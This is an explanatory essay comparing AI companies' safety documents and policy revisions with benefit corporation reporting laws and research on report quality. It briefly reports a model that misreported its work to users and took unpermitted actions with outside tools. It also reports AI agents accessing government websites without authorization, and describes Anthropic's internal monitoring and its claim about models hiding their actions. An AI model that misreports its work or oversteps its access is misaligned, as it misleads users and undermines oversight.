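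In its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also sets out part of its case as numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Mowshowitz notes that, by Anthropic's account, many of the later claims would fail if this one were false. A critic could therefore focus on this claim and look for evidence that the models hide things better than Anthropic believes.

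In this report, Anthropic also revealed Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it uses internally and doesn't plan to release. An unreleased model has no release-day system card, so the public might not otherwise have learned about it. Anthropic said that automated systems monitor internal use and flag suspicious behavior, and that researchers read about 50 of the flagged sessions a week. It also listed weaknesses in this monitoring, including types of use that the monitoring doesn't cover.

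The argument ends in a rating that is harder to check than the steps leading to it. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz would have leaned toward "medium", but points out that none of these words is strictly defined. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in the report and still choose different ratings.

Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report, including temporary lapses, and any goals the company failed to meet. This is a useful check on earlier promises. New York similarly requires a benefit corporation to use its outside standard consistently or explain the change, but that rule covers only how the company measures its performance.

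### What the documents leave out

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details about biological weapons. If a model designed DNA that got past a supplier's checks, publishing the design would give an attacker part of a recipe. A precise description of a filter's weak points could be just as harmful. The same concern applies to security. In 2024, Anthropic published only a general outline of its plans for protecting its models from theft, so as not to help thieves.

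Other omissions protect the business. In the September card, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The card doesn't give the amount of each or name the private datasets. Those details could help competitors, but they could also help a researcher find out whether the model had learned from dangerous biology papers.

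The main reasons Anthropic's policy gives for redacting risk reports are legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy, but it allows others. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and will try to give a brief reason, although it warns that the reason will often be very general. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and outside reviewers may also see more than the public does. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, reports in *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen five passages missing from the public version of the February report.

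Outsiders are much better off when a company marks what it has removed from a report. A New York benefit corporation can remove "proprietary information" from its public report without showing where. Readers of Anthropic's reports at least know that something is missing, so they can ask about it or judge how much the argument depends on it. They still can't tell whether a passage described as a trade secret contains a training method or an embarrassing test result.

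### Compared with a benefit report

A benefit corporation reports mainly on the good it has done, and only one item on New York's list calls for bad news. Safety documents start with the harm a product could do, so a company has to discuss that harm even in a year when nothing goes wrong. A factory owner's benefit report could describe scholarships for local children, but the equivalent of a system card would have to cover what might leak from the factory's tanks.

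Risk reports overlap with benefit reports in one place. Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and the February report had a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. That section is close in subject to a benefit report and probably shares its main weakness. Its claims are harder to check than claims about how a model answers questions about viruses, because no test can show what the world would have been like without Anthropic.

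System cards also appear more often than benefit statements. Anthropic issued cards for three sets of models between 1 September and 9 November 2026, while Delaware requires one benefit statement every two years. A system card comes out while customers and critics can still respond to the release, but they have to compare several cards to see whether the danger is growing, and the September card alone runs to more than 200 pages. A yearly report would make the trend easier to see but might describe a model that the company had already replaced.

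Safety documents also contain many more claims specific enough to be proved wrong. An investigator could check a score of 0.81 on a named virology task against test records, but King Arthur Flour's phrase "some solid waste" offers almost nothing to check. Both kinds of company still choose their own measures. Anthropic decided that a score above 0.80 was notable, much as a Delaware board decides what counts as progress toward its public benefit. Each company also makes the judgment that matters most to the public, whether that is that it did good or that its model is safe enough.

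### STREAM, a standard for the tests

A test score is useful to outsiders only if they know how the testers got it. In August 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template.

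Under STREAM, companies should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how its designers built and graded it, and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance. They should also report the model's results, compare them with people's scores, and explain how they interpreted them. A model's score of 40% on a virology test, for example, could be alarming if experts average 22%, or reassuring if students average 60%. It could also mean very little if the model refused to answer half the questions.

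The September card has much of this information. Anthropic gives the experts' average score on the multiple-choice test, explains where it used a version of the model without safety training, and prints the scale that the expert reviewers used. It also compared the model's work on an RNA design task with that of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Under STREAM, companies should also state what results would have changed their conclusion. Mowshowitz found this missing from the CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5.2.

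Unlike the third-party standards used in benefit reports, which measure a company's conduct, STREAM measures how well a company describes its tests. A company could follow every item in the template and still release a dangerous model, though outsiders would have a better chance of noticing the danger. STREAM would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters, because it applies to tests of what models can do and doesn't require companies to show that their safeguards are switched on.

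## Whether the reports appear, and when

STREAM and the state reporting laws deal with what a document should contain, but some companies never publish one. An outsider can discover this by searching online once the report is due. Researchers who looked for benefit reports in the 2010s found that most benefit corporations had not published one.

### Eight reports from a hundred companies

Supporters of the benefit corporation had promised greater transparency. Murray (2015) tested that promise in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* by trying to find the companies' reports. He expected 30% to 60% of companies to have one, about the rate at which American businesses filed certain tax forms.

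In July 2014, Murray listed the 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, New York, Virginia and Hawaii. State records showed that 23 of them had dissolved, merged or become inactive. Of the remaining 100 companies, 76 had websites, and Murray went through every page of each. Murray contacted the other 24 by email or LinkedIn, since a benefit corporation without a website must give its report to anyone who asks. Murray contacted them all within a week because the social enterprise world is small and companies might hear about the project and quickly write a report.

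Eight of the 100 companies had a report. Five of these were in California and three in New York. None of the 12 active companies in Virginia and Hawaii had one. Murray counted any report, however thin; Patagonia's was 43 pages long and another company's was two. Murray treated the 22 companies that didn't reply as having no report, but leaving them out would raise the rate only from 8% to about 10%.

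*Designed by law* (2018) got a higher figure by asking more companies directly. It covered 151 companies in 12 states that became benefit corporations between 2010 and 2012. Only 15 had posted a report online, about one in ten, close to Murray's result. The researchers then emailed the rest and received 19 more, for a total of 34, or 27% of the 125 companies they considered able to report.

The companies could have already had those 19 reports on file, or they could have written them after the email arrived, as Murray had feared. Either way, a customer who looked online would not have found them.

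*Benefit Corporations* (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019) describes the largest search, which looked for reports on the websites of 1,530 companies identified by B Lab and the state of Minnesota. Most had published none, and many had no website. The excellent reports came from companies that cared about social responsibility before they changed their legal form, or that had B Corp certification. This suggests that the legal duty did not produce the good reports.

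None of these methods would work well on a Delaware company, which can meet its duty with a private statement to stockholders. An outsider who found nothing online could not tell whether the company had failed to write a statement or had kept it private.

### Was the law simply too new?

Murray suggested three reasons for the low rate: companies were still learning about the law, many were tiny, and nobody enforced the duty. The first is the most charitable explanation, and there was certainly some confusion about the law. A representative of Farm from a Box told Murray that the company had no report because it was "in pilot mode without revenue yet", but the law has no exception for companies without revenue. Even a business law textbook of the time wrongly stated that benefit corporations must have a certificate.

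If ignorance of the law were the main cause, the reporting rate should have risen as the law became better known. Murray thought the rate was already rising in 2015, partly because of conversations about the research. But Wilburn and Wilburn still found few reports nine years after Maryland passed the first law.

Vermont is a better test because its law was among the earliest. *Reinvigorating PBC Statute in Vermont* (Healey, Nachamie and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the University of Vermont, examined the law ten years after it took effect. Fewer than two dozen active companies were using the form, and only "a small fraction" of them produced the annual report. Companies complained that the law gave them little guidance on how to report, which is a different problem from not knowing about the duty and one that time alone would not fix.

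Neither study repeated Murray's count in the same four states, so the rate there may well have improved from 8%. Still, ten years should be long enough for companies to get used to a law, especially in a state with so few of them to inform.

The companies often don't last that long. In *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, Staples and Sharma (2026) followed 99 benefit corporations founded in California in 2012 and 2013. Only 18 were still active in 2025. Ordinary startups did about as badly, with 34 of 138 surviving, so the legal form was probably not to blame. But if most companies disappear within a dozen years and new ones replace them, many owners will always be new to the reporting duty, however old the law is. Some of the companies that ignored Murray's messages may also have been close to shutting down.

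Small size is a more plausible excuse for not reporting. Larger companies such as Patagonia did report, while about a quarter of the active companies in Murray's sample had no website. Murray suggested exempting companies with annual revenue below a threshold, perhaps $1 million or even $100,000.

However, Murray cites a British case that makes size look less important. Britain has a legal form for social enterprises, the community interest company, with its own regulator. Nearly all of the more than 10,000 community interest companies reported. The regulator worked part-time with a staff of six and a budget under £300,000, or less than £30 per company. British law differs in other ways, but the example shows that small companies can produce a yearly report when an official is expecting it.

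### Minnesota's deadline

In Minnesota, a public benefit corporation that fails to file its report before April 1 loses its status. Under the statute, the secretary of state "shall revoke" the status, so the office has no discretion. The company then has 30 days to regain it by filing the report and paying a $500 fee.

A Minnesota company must include its type in its legal name, usually as GBC (general benefit corporation) or SBC (specific benefit corporation), so it has to change its name if it loses the status. Since 2015, a company that doesn't change its name within 30 days ceases to exist as a corporation. If a company missed the report intentionally, its shareholders can also demand that it buy back their shares at fair value.

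The Minnesota Secretary of State rejects mailed reports that arrive after the deadline, even if they were postmarked in time, according to the office's *Public Benefit Corporation Information*. Regaining the status by mail costs $540, including the ordinary filing charges, compared with $35 for mailing a report on time.

The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025) lists 87 companies that filed, with a link to each report. They include Butter Bakery Cafe and Lovejoy's Bloody Mary Mix, further evidence that a company can write a report without a sustainability department. Four of the 87 are marked as reinstatements, so they presumably missed the deadline and paid to regain their status.

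The list leaves out any company that lost its status and didn't come back, so the share of companies that filed on time may be lower than 83 of 87, or 95%. If ten companies were missing, the true rate would be 83 of 97, or about 86%. Minnesota's rule raises the rate partly by making companies report and partly by removing the ones that don't. Both effects help outsiders, because once the deadline has passed, the letters GBC after an established company's name are good evidence that the state has a current report on file.

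Connor (2023), in *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*, describes Minnesota as the only state that effectively enforces benefit reporting. Other states also have penalties. New Hampshire's law requires the secretary of state to dissolve a company that fails to make its report available, and New Jersey's revokes a company's benefit corporation status after two years without a report. Connor doesn't explain why enforcement fails in other states, but a penalty for missing reports can't do much unless an official checks which ones are missing. Minnesota makes that check simple by having every company file with the same office by the same date.

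The central file also helps researchers. For *Mandatory ambiguity*, Lucas, Scheve and Gehman (2026) could study every report filed in Minnesota from 2016 to 2024, and assess their quality, without searching hundreds of websites.

### What AI companies promised in Washington and Seoul

AI companies had no comparable legal duty when they began publishing safety documents, but many had made a public promise. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and protect them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. The White House did not arrange for anyone to monitor the results.

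Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the monitoring themselves. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and tried to answer them for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

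OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was about 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

These scores can't be compared directly with Murray's 8%, because Murray counted whole reports and Wang and colleagues counted pieces of evidence. A low score also doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company could have excellent security and publish nothing about it. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either.

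The commitment to report publicly is the fairest test of whether documents appear. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, as might be expected, since this information also helps to sell them. All but Apple had listed uses they considered inappropriate. Less flattering information was harder to find, and even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments publish a report six months later on what they did to meet each one. This would resemble a benefit report but cover a more specific list of promises.

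The next major promise came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that no binding American rule would make them follow through.

By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before or around the time of the Seoul summit, and most of the others did so in the weeks around the Paris meeting. xAI published a draft. The remaining eight companies, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, had published nothing comparable.

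Twelve out of 20 is a poor result for a promise the companies signed, but it is far better than the benefit corporations did under a legal duty. The documents clustered around the summit, which suggests that the date mattered. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025, but that count includes revisions of older frameworks, so it doesn't show how many of the other eight companies have since published one.

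*What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes research finding that companies in other industries were also quick to publish sustainability reports and adopt named frameworks. It is easy to tell whether a report exists, so a company gets credit for one immediately, even from people who never open it.

### Late and missing system cards

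A framework sets out general policy, so it can be a few months late without much harm. A late system card is more serious because people are already using the model and can't see what the developer found in testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It described the release as experimental and said documentation would come later. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. The public could use the model throughout, so the experimental label made little difference to them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

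OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and never issued a system card for it. The company said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning it didn't advance on the most capable models available. OpenAI did include some of the model's results on a web page of safety tests the following month.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was entitled to skip the card. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. The new model was probably more powerful than GPT-4, but probably not more powerful than the best models of April 2025, including OpenAI's own. The commitments don't make clear whether the frontier was supposed to move with the industry. If it does, a company that has already released a stronger model can release a series of capable models without reporting on any of them.

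Google published its card late and OpenAI never published one, and an outsider could establish both facts within minutes. It was harder to tell whether either company had broken a promise, because each could defend itself by citing a definition. Minnesota avoids most such arguments by requiring a report from every company with benefit corporation status, whatever it did that year.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The act defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, so a developer can't exempt a model because it has a better one. This definition improves on the White House wording, but outsiders may have trouble applying it because companies often keep secret how much computing they used.

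Anthropic has published promptly in 2026, including three sets of system cards between September and November. But Anthropic has a long record of publishing such documents, so it can't represent the whole industry. A card published on release day also covers only what the developer knew by then. For example, Anthropic's prompt cards did not reveal the gap in its contractor filters, which the public learned of four months after the gap ended.

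### Why missing cards get noticed

When a company releases a leading AI model, journalists write about it the same day, rival companies test it, and researchers look for the system card because they want the results. Groups such as METR and the Future of Life Institute also track what each company has published. There are perhaps a dozen companies to follow, so one person could check them all in an afternoon.

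Nobody could do that for benefit corporations. The United States has thousands of them, and InfoCamere (2026), which runs the digital systems of Italy's chambers of commerce, counted another 5,968 in Italy. Few people would think to look for a bakery's benefit report, and those who found it missing could do little about it. Murray notes that a customer has no right to sue over a missing report, even if the company admits it never wrote one.

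The White House scores are some evidence for this explanation. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the best-known developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Attention is probably only part of the reason. The famous companies also have more staff to write documents, and some of the commitments were a poor fit for the other companies, which don't mainly build models.

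Attention is a limited substitute for enforcement. It may have helped get Gemini's card published, but it did not produce one for GPT-4.1. It also depends on people noticing a release, and a purely internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2 has none. Minnesota's office avoids this problem with its benefit corporations because it has their names before the reports are due.

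## Who sets the standard and who can change it

A company can publish every report on time and still pick the measure that makes it look best, or change the measure after a bad year. Laws based on B Lab's model try to prevent this by requiring companies to use a standard that an outside body wrote. Delaware lets a company's board write its own standard, and AI companies write their own safety frameworks.

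### What counts as a third-party standard

When the first benefit corporation laws appeared, Reiser (2011) emphasized that they used outside standard-setters, unlike other legal forms for social enterprises. The standard is also part of the company's legal purpose. For example, a bill in the Maine Legislature defined general public benefit as an impact "assessed against a 3rd-party standard".

The model law sets four conditions for such a standard:

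- **Comprehensive:** it covers the company's effects on workers, customers, the community and the environment.
- **Independent:** businesses that the standard assesses, and their industry groups, may hold at most a third of the seats on its author's governing body. They may not provide a material part of its funding.
- **Credible:** its author has the necessary expertise and consults a balanced range of interests, with a period for public comment.
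- **Transparent:** its author publishes the criteria and their weights, who controls revisions, and where its money comes from.

The independence condition is a little awkward for B Lab because businesses it assesses help fund it. Certified companies pay at least $2,000 a year. One could answer that no single company provides a material share of B Lab's funding, and that its reporting tool for benefit corporations is free.

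The model law doesn't require anyone to confirm that a standard meets the conditions. Under the *West Virginia Benefit Corporation Act*, which follows the model, the company's charter or bylaws may name the standard, and otherwise the board adopts one. The people the company is supposed to benefit have no say. *Democratizing the Fourth Sector*, a law review article on B Corp certification, argues that they should help define the benefit and evaluate the results.

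### Choosing a flattering standard

Suppose a furniture maker would score 90 out of 100 for its treatment of workers, 80 for customers, 80 for the community and 30 for the environment. Its board finds two standards that meet all four conditions. Standard A weights the environment at 10% and each of the other areas at 30%, so the company would score 78 overall. Standard B weights the environment at 40% and the others at 20% each, so it would score 62.

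The board chooses A. The next year the factory pollutes a river, and the environmental score falls from 30 to 10. The company's total drops by only two points, to 76, but would have dropped by eight under B. The board has followed all the rules, including the one on consistency. Because the weights are public, a careful reader could recalculate the total with different ones, but only if the company publishes its four separate scores.

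The consistency rule also has a gap. West Virginia's version requires a report to be consistent with "any application of that standard" in earlier ones. Read literally, this doesn't cover a company that switches standards, because it has never applied the new one. New York requires companies to explain their choice of standard, so a company that switched would at least have to give a reason.

Under West Virginia's act, the standard a company chooses also determines what confidential information it may leave out of its public report. A strict standard could therefore stop a company from hiding an embarrassing figure, though a board with such a figure would presumably prefer a lenient one.

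If the furniture maker were a Delaware company, its board could write a standard that measured only how many apprentices the company trained, and the condition of the river would not affect that number.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

AI companies are in much the same position as that Delaware board. They write the thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them and revise the wording. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public history of revisions, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

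Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. According to GovAI, the only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0 so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

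Version 2.0 also relaxed rules that Anthropic had recently failed to meet. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It had also not designed some tests to establish the safety margin that the old policy specified, and the new version did not specify a margin. The changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests can be poor, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the lapses. But an outsider would have trouble telling whether a company changed a deadline because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

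In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before it reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked what such a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson objected that Anthropic has "a defined process" for updates. The change log does record the decision and the reason given for it, which was that the promise would add unnecessary complexity.

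Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The table compares its text with that of version 2.2, from 2025.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Anthropic's own plans, plus recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
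| If safeguards aren't ready | "pause training" until the required security is in place | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors can show strong safety |
| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry recommendations |
| Publishing changes | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

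The newer version omits Anthropic's earlier promise to withdraw a model from use, or delete it, if no other measure could control the risk.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't adopt similar commitments. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy replies that the old policy was presented as unconditional.

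Both have some support in the text. The warning in version 2.2 was in a footnote on page 13, while the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models was in the opening sentence. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. That would have been a worse way to change the standard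 than rewriting it, because the commitment would have seemed unchanged.

The dispute returned in October 2026, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among several criticisms of Anthropic, describing it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. In a long reply, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also argued that Anthropic does much more to raise the industry's standards when it is at the frontier, which implies that it could lose that influence if it paused.

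GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy created a bad incentive, because a company that has to stop when a model crosses a line has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. This seems a better argument for the change than flexibility, because it concerns whether outsiders can trust the company's judgments.

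Under the new policy, outsiders can no longer easily show a breach. If a leaked document had proved in 2025 that Anthropic was still training a model without the required security, critics could have pointed to the promise to pause. Now the duty to delay depends on "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions apply. A critic would have to prove what Anthropic knew about its competitors. Flexibility may justify revising a promise, but it also means that readers should treat the current version as a statement of what the company currently intends.

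### A threshold that kept moving

The threshold for AI that can do AI research has been rewritten most often. In the May 2025 version, its lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached that level, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public got some of what the old rule would have produced.

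Anthropic clarified the remaining threshold in April and revised it again in July. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, the automation of research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools and the tools kept it level, that wouldn't count, even though the tools had doubled the speed of research. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

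Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version has significant redactions. When Anthropic redefines the threshold, it therefore also changes when it must accept an external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for a review earlier, which reduces the problem, but the Trust decides whether to ask.

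### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust cannot veto changes, although it can choose a majority of the board.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal safety advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI must consider at least once a year whether the framework needs updating. It may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 provides for updates at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reason to think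 the framework is no longer adequate. None of the three companies gives an outside body the power to block a change.

OpenAI's requirement for public acknowledgement is useful because a company that relaxes its rules in response to a competitor would have to admit it. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. If one company relaxes a safeguard, a second can cite the first, and a third can cite both, without any of them breaking its own policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation without a change log that gives reasons.

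### OpenAI shelves a model

A standard that a company sets for itself can still lead it to withhold a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help but had done badly on alignment tests.

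Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

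This is better evidence that a standard works than a promise in a framework would be. OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, and anyone could see that the model was not on sale. A company also has little reason to invent a story that its own product deceived people, so Jain's account is fairly credible even without the test records.

Outsiders learned much less about the standard itself. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but Beaumont's report contains no test score or pass mark. Without them, an outsider can't tell how narrowly the model failed, or whether OpenAI set the bar before or after seeing the results. OpenAI's published biology thresholds would not have helped, because they concern a model's capabilities and Astra's problem was its behavior. Even the outcome was unclear, since Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and Beaumont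 wrote that OpenAI was delaying it.

The announcement also has less flattering explanations. It came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and a White House meeting with AI executives, when the industry was under pressure to be accountable, though the timing may well be a coincidence. A stronger explanation is commercial. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product for the programmers who would pay to use it, so safety and business interests probably aligned. Withholding a dangerous model that customers wanted would be stronger evidence of a commitment to safety.

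### What limits changes to the yardstick

Outsiders can compare a company's old and new promises only if the old ones remain available. Anthropic keeps its earlier policies online and provides marked-up comparisons for several of them. It provides no comparison for version 3.0, but so much changed in that version that a marked-up copy might have been hard to read.

Stated reasons for changes are also fairly common, at least formally. The consistency rule calls for them, and Anthropic usually gives them in its change log. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing the safety framework they publish under the act. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for that law, so this requirement may not cover its Responsible Scaling Policy.

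Advance notice is much weaker. Anthropic can now publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. A third-party standard that meets the model law's conditions has to be open to public comment, so a benefit corporation that wanted easier criteria would at least have to find another standard or wait for someone else to write one.

Outside approval is the least common protection. Under the model law, an outside body controls the content of the standard, but the company can still choose a different one. The AI companies decide both what their standards contain and which standard to use.

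With little extra work, a company that changes a measure could report under both the old and new versions for a time. Anthropic did this when it updated its virology test and published both sets of scores. If it did the same for its AI research threshold, it would have to state whether its current models could do the work of the entry-level researcher described in the 2025 policy. Readers could then see whether the new wording had changed the answer.

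## How good the reports are when researchers score them

Several groups of researchers outside the companies have written rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each mark, and used them to grade benefit reports or AI safety documents. The companies therefore can't pick criteria that make them look good.

### Nine years of reports from Minnesota

Most researchers can grade only the benefit reports they find, and the companies that publish reports probably have the most to report. Lucas and colleagues avoided this problem by using Minnesota's central file, which also contains reports from companies that did not want to write them.

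The researchers developed a scale with five dimensions of report quality, turned it into a rubric, and had a language model rate every report filed from 2016 to 2024. Basing the scale on human judgment was sensible, because if they had only asked a model whether each report was good, nobody could have told which qualities raised the ratings.

A language model can grade hundreds of reports without getting tired or gradually becoming stricter, as human graders do. But it may give higher marks to long, fluent text whatever its instructions, so people should grade a sample by hand and compare their marks with the model's.

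Lucas and colleagues found that B Corp certification increases both the length and the quality of benefit reports. These may partly be the same finding, since a longer report has more room for content that earns points on the rubric.

Connor describes earlier work in which Lucas used computer text analysis on the Minnesota reports from 2016 to 2022. Companies with B Corp certification wrote the most extensive reports, followed by uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab, and then all the others. Lucas concluded that private standard-setters play a large part in getting companies to report properly. Connor agrees, but has a reason to favor that conclusion because Connor runs a center that promotes industry self-regulation.

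### Italian reports, sentence by sentence

Italy also requires benefit corporations to report every year and to assess themselves against an outside standard. Riso, Cantele and Bracci (2025), in *Sustainable but Not Accountable?*, graded the 171 reports they could find from 1,569 companies. They sorted the sentences in each report under 25 topics, from wages to water use, and calculated four measures:

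- **Quantity:** how much the company disclosed, compared with what its size and industry would predict.
- **Density:** the share of sentences that dealt with a listed topic.
- **Accuracy:** 1 point for a sentence with no figures, 2 for one with a figure and 3 for one with an amount of money.
- **Goals:** 1 point for a sentence about past actions or results, 2 for one about the assessment against the outside standard and 3 for one about future aims.

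"Accuracy" is a misleading name, because the researchers measured how exact a sentence was without checking whether it was true. A sentence saying that a bakery gave 4,000 loaves to food banks would score two points. It would score three if it also said what the loaves were worth, even if the bakery had made up both numbers.

The weights for goals are also questionable, because promises are the easiest part of a report to write. Under these weights, a bakery that promised to donate 5,000 loaves next year would get three times the credit of one that had donated 4,000 last year. Riso and colleagues wanted to reward forward planning, and they point out that the accuracy measure already gives credit for results.

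The average overall score was 0.273 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best report scored 0.64. Riso and colleagues conclude that quality is generally low, but these numbers are weaker evidence for that than they look. The quantity measure compares each company with its peers, so its average is close to zero however good the reports are, which pulls the overall average down. The other three measures averaged about 0.37. That figure also depends on the sample, because the researchers set the lowest result on each measure at 0 and the highest at 1. If every company improved by the same amount, the average would not change.

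The researchers' more specific observations are better evidence. The reports relied mostly on description, gave few figures, and spent many sentences on matters the law didn't require them to cover.

Of the 171 companies, 51 had B Corp certification. Riso and colleagues found no clear link between certification and the overall score, but certified companies scored higher on accuracy. Companies with an auditor in their governance scored lower on goals. The researchers suggest that an auditor makes a company more careful about predictions that nobody can verify yet. If so, these companies lost marks for caution that an outsider might welcome.

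Riso and colleagues also describe a study by Esposito and colleagues (2025), who analyzed the reports of 132 Italian benefit corporations by hand. Larger and more profitable companies wrote better reports, and so did companies with more debt. The link with size and profit makes sense because a good report takes staff time. Companies with more debt may write more carefully to satisfy their lenders, but that is only a guess.

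### Does certification make the difference?

Certified companies wrote better reports overall than uncertified ones in Minnesota, but in Italy their reports were only more exact. The difference may come from the samples as much as the rubrics. Riso and colleagues found no report from almost nine in ten of the Italian companies, so the uncertified companies they graded were probably more diligent than most, which would narrow the gap with the certified companies. Minnesota's law, by contrast, keeps less diligent companies in the sample.

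Certification could well improve a company's reports. To qualify, a company has to answer detailed questions about its workers, suppliers and environmental effects, so it already has many of the figures when it writes a report.

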